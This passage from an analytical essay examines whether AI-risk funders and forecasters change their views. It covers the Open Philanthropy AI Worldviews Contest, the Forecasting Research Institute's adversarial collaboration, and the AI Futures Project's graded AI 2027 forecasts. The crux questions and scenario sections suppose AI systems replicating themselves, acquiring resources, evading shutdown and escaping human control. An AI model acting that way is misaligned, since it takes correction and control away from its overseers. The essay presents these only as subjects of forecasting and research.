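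The scope was also narrow. An essay arguing that AI was dangerous but that grants could do little about it could have changed where the money went, but would not have changed any of the three probabilities. The fund also did not plan to read every entry. It would rely partly on people it trusted to flag good ones, which favoured writers those people already knew or understood.

The Future Fund's prize design was never tested. FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, six weeks before the deadline, and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead added a note to the announcement saying the prizes were very unlikely to be paid.

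### Open Philanthropy's smaller contest

Later that month Open Philanthropy (2022) announced its own contest, which would accept work written for the Future Fund's. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) described it as the "spiritual successor" to the earlier competition. It opened in March 2023 and closed on 31 May. Entrants had to estimate either the probability of AGI by 2043 or the probability of an existential catastrophe from loss of control, given AGI by 2070. The six prizes ranged from $25,000 to $50,000 and totaled $225,000, less than half of one $500,000 award from the Future Fund.

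A bigger difference than the money was that Open Philanthropy dropped the thresholds and promised to pay the six best entries whether or not they changed anyone's mind. This was better for entrants, but it meant that awarding a prize no longer showed that the funder had changed its mind.

Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules* (2023) limited judging to its own employees and contractors, who gave each essay two scores from 0 to 10. One score, worth 67% of the total, was for uncovering considerations that changed a judge's beliefs about the timing of AGI or the threat from it. The other, worth 33%, was for clarifying the concepts involved. The rules also disqualified any entry that "disparages or injures the reputation or goodwill" of Open Philanthropy. That is probably a standard legal clause, but it is odd in a contest that invited entrants to argue that the organization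 has misdirected its money.

Open Philanthropy (2023) kept the judges' names secret so that entrants would not write for one person, but it published the range of their estimates. The judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at about 10% to 45%, matching the Future Fund's two thresholds. Their estimates of the chance of catastrophe given AGI ran from about 5% to 50%, a wider range than the Future Fund's 7% to 35%. Moving from 5% to 50% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19 to 1, which is more than the Future Fund required for its hardest $1.5 million prize.

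Colleagues with access to the same internal research therefore gave estimates that differed by more than the Future Fund had hoped an essay would move Beckstead's. Some of the spread came from including both global health and AI staff. Even so, Open Philanthropy evidently did not need its staff to agree on a probability to fund AI safety. An essay might have halved one judge's estimate without changing the grants, because others at the organization already held the lower figure.

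### What the winners argued

Open Philanthropy received 135 entries. Schukraft (2023) named six winners in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, and all six essays challenged the case for urgent concern in some way. Three of them illustrate the range.

**Interest rates.** In *AGI and the EMH*, which shared first place, Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the view that prices already reflect what investors know.) People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to die. Either belief should push up long-term interest rates. A standard economic model gives the relationship for the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation:

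r = ρ + γg + d

Here ρ is how impatient people are, g is the growth rate of consumption, γ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them, and d is the yearly chance that everyone dies. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, growth at 2% and no chance of extinction, the real rate is 3%. If investors expected AI to raise growth to 10%, the real rate would be 11%. If they expected 2% growth and a 5% yearly chance of extinction, it would be 8%. In early 2023 the real rate on 30-year US government debt was under 2%.

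The obvious reply is that most investors had not thought about the question. Those who had could not easily correct the price, since a bet on long-term rates can lose money for years before it pays, and investors could not use their winnings if AI killed them. The essay allowed for this by concluding that either AGI was far off or the market was badly wrong. If the market was wrong, people who expected AGI could profit by betting that rates would rise. Progress in AI since 2023 makes it more likely that the market was wrong.

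**The analogy with evolution.** Quintin Pope's essay, the other first-prize winner, answered an argument that Soares of MIRI had made in 2022. Soares expected AI systems at some point to take a "sharp left turn", becoming much more capable in a short time. Whatever had kept their goals acceptable would then fail to keep up. Human history seems to offer a precedent. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but after their abilities grew suddenly, they invented contraception.

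Pope thought the precedent depended on a peculiarity of evolution. Natural selection shaped people's genes, but each person had to learn almost everything from scratch, and most of that knowledge died with them. Once language and culture allowed people to pass knowledge on, human abilities grew quickly because much less learning was lost. AI developers directly adjust what a system has learned, and new systems already start from a vast store of human writing, so there is no comparable loss to eliminate. Critics replied that a similar jump could still come later, for instance when AI systems do their own research and build on each other's discoveries. They also pointed out that evolution is not the only reason to expect a jump. Pope's argument removes one reason for alarm, so how far it should lower a reader's estimate depends on how much the reader had relied on that reason.

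Alex Bates, who won a third prize, worked from Carlsmith's chain of premises, treating the probability of each step as uncertain and calculating the risk for many possible combinations. The probabilities are multiplied together, so one low number makes the product small. Most combinations therefore gave a low risk and a few gave a very high one. Bates's headline estimate was under 2%.

The risk estimate depends heavily on how one averages. Suppose there is an even chance that the true risk is 30% or 1%. The ordinary average is 15.5%, almost exactly Beckstead's figure. If one instead multiplies the two odds and takes the square root, as many forecasters do when they combine estimates, the result is about 6%, below the Future Fund's lower threshold. The standard objection is that a funder who wants to minimize expected harm should use 15.5%, since nearly all of the expected harm comes from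 the 30% case. Bates's method could still be useful for strategy. If the danger is concentrated in a few kinds of future, it makes sense to identify them and prepare for them.

Open Philanthropy gave a further $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a 2022 forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, which Schukraft called "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". The award was 50% larger than a first prize, although nobody had entered the tournament in the contest. Open Philanthropy had not funded the tournament, but in December 2022 it had recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's later research, so the institute was already a grantee when it received the award.

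### Whether anything changed

The judges did not endorse everything in the winning essays. Schukraft explained that they sometimes liked an entry because it argued crisply for a conclusion they rejected, and that a different panel might reasonably have picked different winners. When a reader asked how Open Philanthropy's views had changed, he replied that even among the judges he "wouldn't interpret these entries as collectively moving our views a ton". He added that Open Philanthropy had been looking for the best challenges to its views, so it was no surprise that the winners were more sceptical than its staff. Another reader asked which essays had changed anyone's mind and in what way. Two-thirds of each essay's score was supposed to measure this, but the announcement gave no scores and no before-and-after estimates.

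The reaction also showed the kind of criticism that a change toward lower risk might have drawn. Schukraft had only handed out prizes and had not lowered any estimate, but one commenter was still upset that the choice of winners made Open Philanthropy look less worried just when, in the commenter's opinion, the problem had become most urgent.

In the three years since, Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has moved in the opposite direction from the winning essays. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger wrote that he had initially doubted whether the AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. He had kept expecting progress to slow down, and he was struck by how much more accurate people with short timelines had been. In *A personal letter on transformative AI* (2026), George Rosenfeld, a deputy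 director there, says that he too was sceptical for a long time, until AI repeatedly progressed faster than his more conservative predictions. He thinks humanity will more likely than not avoid the worst outcomes, but that AI still probably poses a greater risk than any other problem.

The grants have grown accordingly. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organization committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. By September 2026 it was on course for more than $1 billion that year. The head of this work attributes shorter timelines to rapid progress in AI, coding agents, AI companies' revenue and personal experience of using the systems. None of these three accounts credits the contest or any of its essays.

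Growth in AI grants is an imperfect measure of belief about the risk, because the organization's main funder, Good Ventures, is accelerating its giving to other causes too. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, describes a comparable surge in global health, with commitments of $4.5 billion from 2026 through 2028. Some of the growth in AI grants would probably have happened even if nobody's estimate of the risk had changed.

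Coefficient Giving has therefore changed its estimate, toward earlier AGI, and its strategy, but its thesis is the same as in 2023. It spends more, approves grants faster and has a team planning for the possibility that transformative AI arrives within a few years. The contest fails all three tests of causation: Open Philanthropy did not say in advance which argument would move it, it does not credit the essays, and progress in AI explains the change better. The contest also invited arguments for lower risk, so it is unlikely to have caused a shift toward urgency.

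### Weak arguments or partial judges

One explanation for the small effect is that the essays' arguments didn't warrant a larger one. Staff had spent years on these questions and probably knew most of the objections. Events have since shown that they were right not to be reassured about timelines. Berger notes that domain experts have recently predicted the pace of AI better than superforecasters have, which also weakens part of the tournament's challenge. But most of the winning essays were about whether advanced AI would escape human control, and faster progress is little evidence on that question. Pope's argument about evolution, for example, could be correct even if AGI arrives next year.

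A funder may also have a good reason to be unmoved by a prize-winning argument. If it offers $50,000 for the best case against its views, it will receive some clever essays whether its views are right or wrong, so it should update on how good the best essay is compared with what it expected. Small updates can add up, however. If six essays had each supplied independent evidence of only 1.2 to 1 against catastrophe, the combined evidence would have been 3 to 1, enough to lower an estimate of 15% to below 6%. Since the judges moved little, they must have found the arguments weaker than that, overlapping, or already familiar.

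The other explanation is that the funder was judging challenges to its own views. David Thorstad, a philosopher, raised this concern when the contest opened. He argued that effective altruists have strong and unusual views about AI, and that people in such groups tend to reinforce each other's opinions. A foundation offering a scientific prize would normally put one or two of its own people on the panel and fill the other places with outside experts. Schukraft shared the worry about groupthink and said Open Philanthropy had considered outside judges. It decided against them because the aim was to inform its own thinking, and an outsider could not easily represent its point of view. Beckstead had defended the Future Fund's arrangement on similar grounds.

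That defence is correct about which essays influenced Open Philanthropy's staff, since only they can say. But they are less suited to judge whether the essays *should* have influenced them, because their own opinion is what is being tested. Commenters on the Future Fund's announcement had already described a worrying precedent. Outside academics had reviewed several Open Philanthropy reports on the future of AI, and some had disagreed strongly. One report considered whether AI could raise economic growth to 30% a year. The economist Ben Jones thought this very unlikely, and another economist, Dietrich Vollrath, put the chance at "Like 0% low". After such reviews, Karnofsky concluded that his view had survived, and he believed it more strongly than before. Someone replied in defence of the reports that the reviewers had also praised them, and that it helps to know exactly why some experts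 disagree. But the commenter who raised the reviews wanted to know why the reviews had changed so little before spending time on another critique.

The panel chose sceptical essays as winners, although it could have protected its thesis by rewarding essays that claimed the risk was even higher. This counts against the charge that it picked winners to suit its own views. Any bias would have come afterwards, in how far the judges let those essays change their estimates, and outsiders cannot check this.

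Failing to find objections to a thesis can be evidence for it, but only if the searcher would recognize a good objection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that impartial judges have a 60% chance of finding a persuasive essay if the thesis is badly wrong and a 10% chance if it is right. If they find none, that supports the thesis by 0.90 / 0.40, or 2.25 to 1. If reluctant judges have chances of 10% and 5%, finding none supports the thesis by only 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06 to 1. Outsiders would see the same result in both contests and couldn't tell how strongly it supports the thesis.

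Weakness could plausibly explain the judges' response to the essay on interest rates. For the essays on control, Open Philanthropy published too little to show which explanation is right. The judges were already scoring how far each essay changed their beliefs, and the range of their estimates was already public, so Open Philanthropy could easily have fixed this by releasing the scores and a second set of estimates without the judges' names. A few outside experts could also have given estimates before and after reading the same six essays. If their estimates had moved much further than the staff's, that would have been a sign that the judges were too attached to their thesis.

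## Agreeing in advance on what evidence would matter: the Forecasting Research Institute experiment

In April and May 2023, while Open Philanthropy's essay contest was still open, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an experiment on the same risk. Unlike the contest, the experiment recorded each participant's estimate of the risk before and after, and the evidence each expected to change it. The institute studies how well people predict events, and it later received the contest's extra $75,000 award for a tournament it had held in 2022. Open Philanthropy also funded the experiment.

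The experiment used *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree have to describe each other's positions fairly and agree beforehand on what evidence would shift each side's views. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the full account, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, in March 2024. A later version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis*. Its subtitle refers to the "limits" of adversarial collaboration, where the earlier one referred to its "potential and pitfalls".

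### Eight weeks of argument

The participants were 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI risk. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. In the 2022 tournament, all 11 had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the institute found them partly through Open Philanthropy's staff. Everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

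Participants argued on an online forum and met in pairs by video every two weeks. On these calls they summarized each other's views before looking for cruxes. Most sceptics also attended question sessions with AI risk specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency.

| | Concerned group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate before | 25% | 0.10% |
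| Median estimate after | 20% | 0.12% |
| Mean estimate before | 28.4% | 0.54% |
| Mean estimate after | 23.8% | 0.46% |
| Members who raised their estimate | 0 | 5, plus one who corrected a typing error |
| Members who lowered it | 6 | 4 |
| Median hours spent | 31 | 80 |

The medians moved only slightly closer together. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.3 to 1 would justify the concerned group's change, and a ratio of 1.2 to 1 would justify the sceptics'. Moving someone from 0.12% to 20% requires a ratio of about 208 to 1, compared with 17 to 1 for the hardest of the Future Fund's prizes.

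Even this small change came mostly from outside the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the reaction of governments and the public to AI risk that spring, just after OpenAI released GPT-4. One of the three went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason. A fourth participant had found the record of *Homo sapiens* displacing related species less bleak than expected, a fifth gave more weight to an AI takeover that leaves people alive, and the sixth gave no reason.

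One sceptic did revise an estimate by reasoning about it. This participant started at 0.000001% and saw about a 50% chance of changing that figure over the next seven years, almost certainly upward. Today's estimate must equal the average of the estimates one expects to hold later, so the participant concluded that the figure was too low and raised it tenfold. The participant then raised it tenfold again, "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

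At the end of the project, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched what the other side had written, so misunderstanding does not explain the stalemate well. However, a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the sceptics had left out one of the concerned participants' arguments, that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

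The groups also agreed on more than you would expect from their headline forecasts. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people very unhappy within the next thousand years, and the concerned group saw a 40% chance. They differed mainly on timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. An organization whose thesis is simply that "AI risk is high", with no date attached, could therefore count some of these sceptics as supporters.

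### How to measure a crux

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The institute turned the most promising into questions, and participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four others. Nearly all the questions were due to be settled by 2030. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and how high they would consider the long-run risk if it happened.

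Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated each question's *value of information*, which is how much a person can expect to learn from the answer. This takes into account how likely each answer is as well as how much it would change the person's mind. A terrifying event that almost certainly will not happen may score low. The formula is

value = P(C) × D(yes) + P(not C) × D(no)

Here C is the event in question, and D is the size of the change in belief after each answer. If p is today's estimate of the risk and q is the new one, then, with logarithms to base 10,

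D = q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

One of the report's examples is someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. This person sees a 35% chance that AI systems will replicate themselves and avoid shutdown by 2030, and would then raise the estimate to 28%. The averaging rule fixes the estimate if the event does not happen:

(0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65 = 0.157

value = 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00266 = 0.0045

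Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.217 to the same person, so the question provides about 2% of the value of perfect knowledge, which counted as a good crux in this experiment.

The researchers calculated the estimate for "no" this way for every question instead of asking participants for it. This made the forecasts consistent, but participants never had to commit to an estimate for when an expected event doesn't happen.

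The table gives the median answers for six of the questions. The medians in a row can come from different people, so they do not always average out to the group's overall estimate.

| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens: concerned / sceptical | Concerned group's risk estimate: if yes / if no | Sceptics' risk estimate: if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.10% |
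| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are formally at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| AI forecasts better than a team of superforecasters | 33% / 19% | 26% / 21% | 0.20% / 0.10% |
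| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like its own members would change their minds. The opinions of alignment researchers mattered a great deal to the concerned group but not at all to the median sceptic. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that participants planned just to copy their peers. More likely, participants assumed that if people they trusted had changed their minds, there must be convincing new evidence. That is sensible for one person, but if every organization in a field makes changing its mind depend on its allies' opinions, each may wait for the others, and a whole community can become locked in even if everyone is sincere.

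Six questions had no value for the median member of either group. They included whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 and whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before release. Campaigners and commentators on both sides often argue about these topics. Participants who thought 4% growth irrelevant pointed out that the US had grown that fast in the late 1990s, and that growth is weak evidence of whether AI is under control.

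### How much the best shared crux would settle

A question can be informative to one side without bringing the two sides closer together, so the institute also calculated how far each answer would narrow or widen the gap between them, for all 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The best question by this measure concerned METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Participants forecast whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation. For 49 of the 121 pairs, one of two versions of this question was the best available crux.

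The report gives the example of the pair in the middle of the ranking, under the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.20% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. Blake put the chance that the evaluators would find these abilities at 15%. Blake's risk estimate would rise to 0.22% if they did and fall to 0.196% if they didn't. Yael put the chance at 31.5%, and Yael's risk estimate would rise to 30.5% or fall to 19.4%.

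Gap if yes: 30.5 − 0.22 = 30.3 points

Gap if no: 19.4 − 0.196 = 19.2 points

The researchers combined the pair's two probabilities for the finding by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 22.17%. The expected gap is then

0.2217 × 30.3 + 0.7783 × 19.2 = 21.7 points

Resolving the crux closes about one point of the 22.7-point gap. Rosenberg and colleagues report a remaining gap of 21.48 points, a reduction of 5.35%. This reduction is slightly larger than plain averaging gives because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale.

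If the evaluators found the abilities, Yael and Blake would both be more worried, but Yael's estimate would rise so much more than Blake's that they would end up further apart. They would move closer together if 2030 arrived without the finding, because Yael would then be a little less worried.

The gap is expected to narrow by even that one point only because Yael and Blake disagree about what the evaluators will find. At Yael's probability of 31.5%, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, while at Blake's 15%, it falls to 20.9. A crux can therefore be expected to bring two people together only if they make different near-term predictions. In this experiment they often didn't, at least not by enough to account for a 200-fold difference in the final odds.

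Some concerned participants would even have welcomed a positive finding, because it would show that evaluators were good enough to catch dangerous abilities early. For a few pairs, the question would therefore widen the disagreement on average. Other questions would widen it more. For example, if alignment researchers halved their estimates, the concerned group would become much less worried and most sceptics would not react. But both groups thought it more likely that the researchers would not lower their estimates this much, in which case the concerned group would become more worried and the gap would grow.

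There are innocent reasons why no question did better. The years to 2030 are a small part of the period to 2100. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% also cannot, without contradiction, expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%, because the average of their possible future estimates would then exceed 0.1%. Participants may have imagined different events for the same question. Someone who expects dangerous AI may picture a system that resists a powerful government, while a sceptic may picture one that barely meets the definition. Better questions may also exist, and the institute invited readers to propose them.

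### What has happened since

Most of the questions resolve in 2030, so the main test of whether participants will revise their views as they said they would is still to come. The METR question could resolve earlier, but only if the evaluators find all three abilities, in real conditions or a close simulation, by their own standard of what counts as effective. That standard matters a great deal, because evading deactivation could mean anything from restarting a backup copy to hiding inside a secure data centre.

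The mathematics question matters much less to either group, because by their own forecasts the answer should barely change their views on catastrophe. It was whether AI would, by 2030, solve the Collatz conjecture or any of the problems then unsolved on David Hilbert's 1900 list or among the Millennium Prize problems. Both groups thought this unlikely, and the concerned group thought it less likely than the sceptics did. The median concerned participant would put the risk of catastrophe at 20% if AI solved one of the problems and 23.8% if it did not. The median sceptic would put it at 0.12% and 0.10% respectively.

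AI has apparently not yet passed the forecasting test. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that AI systems scored lower than professional forecasters in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, though one of the differences was not statistically significant. The professionals still led every individual system on the current leaderboard. Several papers have claimed that AI matches superforecasters, but their tests used questions whose answers were already known, and information about the outcome can leak into such tests.

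The experiment offers some early evidence that people may not follow their stated conditions. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would barely change their estimates. Within weeks, three of them had lowered their estimates because policymakers were paying more attention. These three may have been reacting to a broader change in public attitudes than the questions described, but Rosenberg and colleagues consider the two responses inconsistent.

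The conditions people gave for changing their minds could also depend on how long they thought about them. One question was about two AI-caused disasters, the first causing at least 10,000 deaths or $1 billion in damage and the second bigger. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said these would raise the risk to 37%. When the institute asked again and allowed about an hour, the median answer was 17%, below the group's starting estimate. Some people presumably decided that a disaster would frighten governments into acting. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. An organization that quickly drafts conditions for changing its thesis could easily be wrong even about whether an event should raise or lower its estimate of the risk.

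### Whether short-run accuracy identifies the better forecaster

Even if cruxes settle so little, registered forecasts might still help show whose judgement to trust. This can be tested with the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and specialists made predictions about AI and other threats, with rewards for persuasive arguments. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much.

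By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved, and the institute scored the answers of 169 participants. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had predicted that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2035, and the experts had predicted 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The experts were closer on that question, but across the tournament, participants' accuracy on short-run questions was unrelated to their views on long-run risk, so a good record over three years was no reason to prefer either the worried or the unworried participants.

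This seriously limits registered forecasts as a safeguard, though 38 questions are not many, and the tournament also covered subjects such as nuclear and biological threats. Predicting test scores well may require different skills from judging whether people can control a superhuman system. Registered forecasts can still expose a bad model of AI progress, but they are weaker evidence about a thesis that depends mostly on what happens after that progress.

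The institute's more recent expert panel supports the same conclusion. In its 2026 waves, experts raised their expectations of AI's impact. That is an estimate change, and it could raise or lower the estimated risk. The 2023 experiment asked how an extreme version of such impact, a year before 2070 in which the world economy grows by more than 15%, would affect the risk of catastrophe. Ten of the 22 participants thought it would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no difference. Those who expected lower risk reasoned that people who could get so much useful work out of AI must have learned to control it. The concerned group split six to five in favour of lower risk.

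### What carries over to organizations

The participants were individuals with less to lose than an organization has. The institute paid them by the hour and published their views under aliases, and no donor would leave if they changed their minds. They also spent far longer on the other side's arguments than most boards would, yet they hardly changed their views. So an organization that keeps its thesis through several years of news is not necessarily locked in, because people with much weaker incentives to keep their views also keep them.

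Incentives may still have played some part. One commenter on the institute's summary suggested that the concerned group relied on long theoretical arguments because anyone predicting a break with the past has to. Another agreed that this was probably the explanation, but said that such arguments about the future are usually wrong and that the concerned group was less free to drop them. If AI safety researchers are right, this commenter argued, they are among the most important people in history, while a superforecaster loses little by moving from 0.1% to 2%. The experiment cannot show how much this mattered, but the side with supposedly more at stake made the larger change in percentage points, and all of its revisions were toward lower risk.

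The size of the disagreement probably carries over less well to organizations. The institute deliberately chose people with views far apart, and an organization's staff and critics may be closer together. A big difference in probability also does not always lead an organization to a different choice. One participant argued that governments should respond in the same way to a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity. A group that agrees may find it easier to admit that a much lower estimate is right, because it could keep its strategy.

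An organization can easily use this method. Before publishing a change condition, it can write down how likely the event is and what it would believe if the event did or did not happen, then calculate how much it expects to learn. A condition that would lower its estimate from 20% to 19% may be sincere, but the change is too small to threaten the thesis by itself, though several conditions together could. If Yael saw four independent negative results, each as strong as the absence of METR's finding, 22.9% would fall to about 11%. The actual fall would probably be smaller, because findings about AI overlap, and the institute did not ask how answers would combine. Even 11% would give an organization like PauseAI a strong reason to exist.

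## The AI Futures Project's dated forecasts

Unlike the participants in that experiment, who made their forecasts under aliases, the AI Futures Project publishes dated forecasts under its authors' names, and much of its influence comes from these forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, runs the small nonprofit. It holds that AI systems better than top experts at almost everything could arrive within a few years, and that the companies building them are not on track to keep them under control.

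Kokotajlo became known for a 2021 blog post, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which forecast five years of AI progress. He correctly predicted that language models would improve by writing out their reasoning and that companies would spend $100 million on a single training run. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* also lists some of his mistakes. He expected US limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024, almost two years after they actually began, and a surge of AI-written propaganda that did not come.

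In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Alexander and three colleagues published a more ambitious sequel, *AI 2027*. It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain as its AI systems take over its coding, then its research, and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. In one ending OpenBrain races ahead, and in the other it slows down. Kokotajlo and his colleagues said their goal was predictive accuracy, and they wanted people to be able to judge years later who had been right. They also promised thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

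### The scenario's dates and the authors' own

The authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though many readers took it as their prediction. Their medians, the dates by which they saw a 50% chance, were later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives medians of 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for his co-author Eli Lifland. The most likely year and the median differ when a forecaster thinks AGI could take much longer than expected but cannot come much sooner. That forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still put over half the probability on later years.

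The launch announcement had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", so the group did not hide the difference between its most likely year and its medians. But it admits that it did not report the medians very prominently, and it added a clarification to the scenario only in November 2025. When it published new medians, several newspapers compared them with the old most likely year and so overstated the delay. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 from late 2022, before drafting began, until he moved it to 2028 two months before publication.

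If 2027 ends without AGI, the scenario will have been wrong about its central date, but Kokotajlo's median will still be in the future and Lifland's further off. The scenario's finer details are even weaker tests of the forecasters' views. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the authors tried to give the likeliest answer on the main points, such as timing and misalignment, and then filled in details that they knew were individually unlikely.

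### Nineteen months of revisions

The group has changed its milestones along with its dates. It now uses three:

- An *automated coder* is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2025 the group forecast a slightly more capable "superhuman coder" instead.
- With a *superhuman AI researcher*, a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.
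- The group counts a system as AGI if it is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The table gives medians unless it says otherwise, with Kokotajlo's first and Lifland's second.

| Published | Automated coder | AGI | Progress compared with the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025: *AI 2027* | – / 2030 (superhuman coder) | 2028 / 2031 | – |
| July and August 2025: separate statements | – | End of 2029 / 2033 | – |
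| December 2025 and January 2026: new model | Late 2029 / early 2032 | December 2030 / January 2035 | – |
| February 2026: first grading | – | – | About 65% of the pace |
| April 2026: Q1 update | Mid-2028 / mid-2030 | About 1.5 years earlier for both | – |
| August 2026: second update | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | 70–90% of the pace |
| November 2026: third update | All authors expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | 35–65% chance before 2028 | AI-driven speed-up is five months ahead |

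The forecast dates moved later through 2025 and earlier through 2026. An organization locked into a particular date would not have moved them. But every row shows a change in an estimate, and the thesis stayed the same throughout.

### How the group grades itself

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gives each measurable prediction a pace. A pace of 1 means events are keeping up with the scenario, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast. For example, OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025, and the scenario had the leading company reach $500 billion in June. OpenAI got there in October, taking about six months instead of two, so the pace was roughly a third.

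They then averaged the paces and stretched the rest of the story to fit. In the scenario, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace,

21 / 0.65 = 32 months

which puts the start of the takeoff in December 2027. The same calculation moves its end from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected companies' computing power and staff to grow more slowly in future, so they adjusted the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

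Individual predictions did better or worse than the average:

- *Hit: revenue.* The scenario had the leading company earning at a rate of $18 billion a year by late 2025. OpenAI reached about $20 billion.
- *Hit: personal assistants.* The authors expected companies to advertise AI agents that could order food or book things online, and expected few people to use them. OpenAI released such an agent in July 2025, and it struggled to find users.
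- *Miss: fixing software.* They predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real programs. The best model scored 74.5%.
- *Miss: China.* In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's leading AI projects in mid-2026. By August the AI Futures Project had seen no sign of this.

The software prediction failed by a wide margin, but other forecasters also expected too much. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a separate survey whose respondents predicted a score of 88% on the same test by the end of the year. The actual score was 81%. Over a longer period, most forecasters underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had predicted much slower progress than occurred,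 AI experts somewhat slower, and company leaders slightly faster. The scenario also predicted slightly faster progress than occurred, which makes it a comparatively good forecast.

The grading has a serious weakness because it can treat almost any failure as a delay. Kokotajlo checks whether events are roughly on track or "veering off in a different direction entirely", and if they are on track, he adjusts the speed. He does not say how slow progress would have to be before he concluded that the story was wrong. One critic pointed out that, in the first grading, AI's speed-up of AI research was advancing at only about 17% of the forecast pace. The takeoff depends on that speed-up more than on anything else the group graded. Adjusting the timeline by this measure alone would have moved the start of the takeoff to mid-2035.

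### Choosing the score after seeing the results

The AI Futures Project registered its predictions before the outcomes but chose the scoring rule afterwards. Seven of its 15 numerical predictions were about computing power. Averaging by category put progress at 58% to 66% of the predicted pace, while averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group preferred the first method because it did not want computing power to dominate the result. That reason is sensible, and the group published the alternatives. But the choice of average could move the start of takeoff by 11 months, from May 2027 at 84% of the predicted pace to April 2028 at 58%.

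In August 2026 the group changed the rules again, dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the software test, and the computing predictions for late 2025. It wanted to measure recent progress, for which old predictions are less useful. Some of the improvement from 65% to between 70% and 90% could come from this change in method, because the software test had been one of the worst misses.

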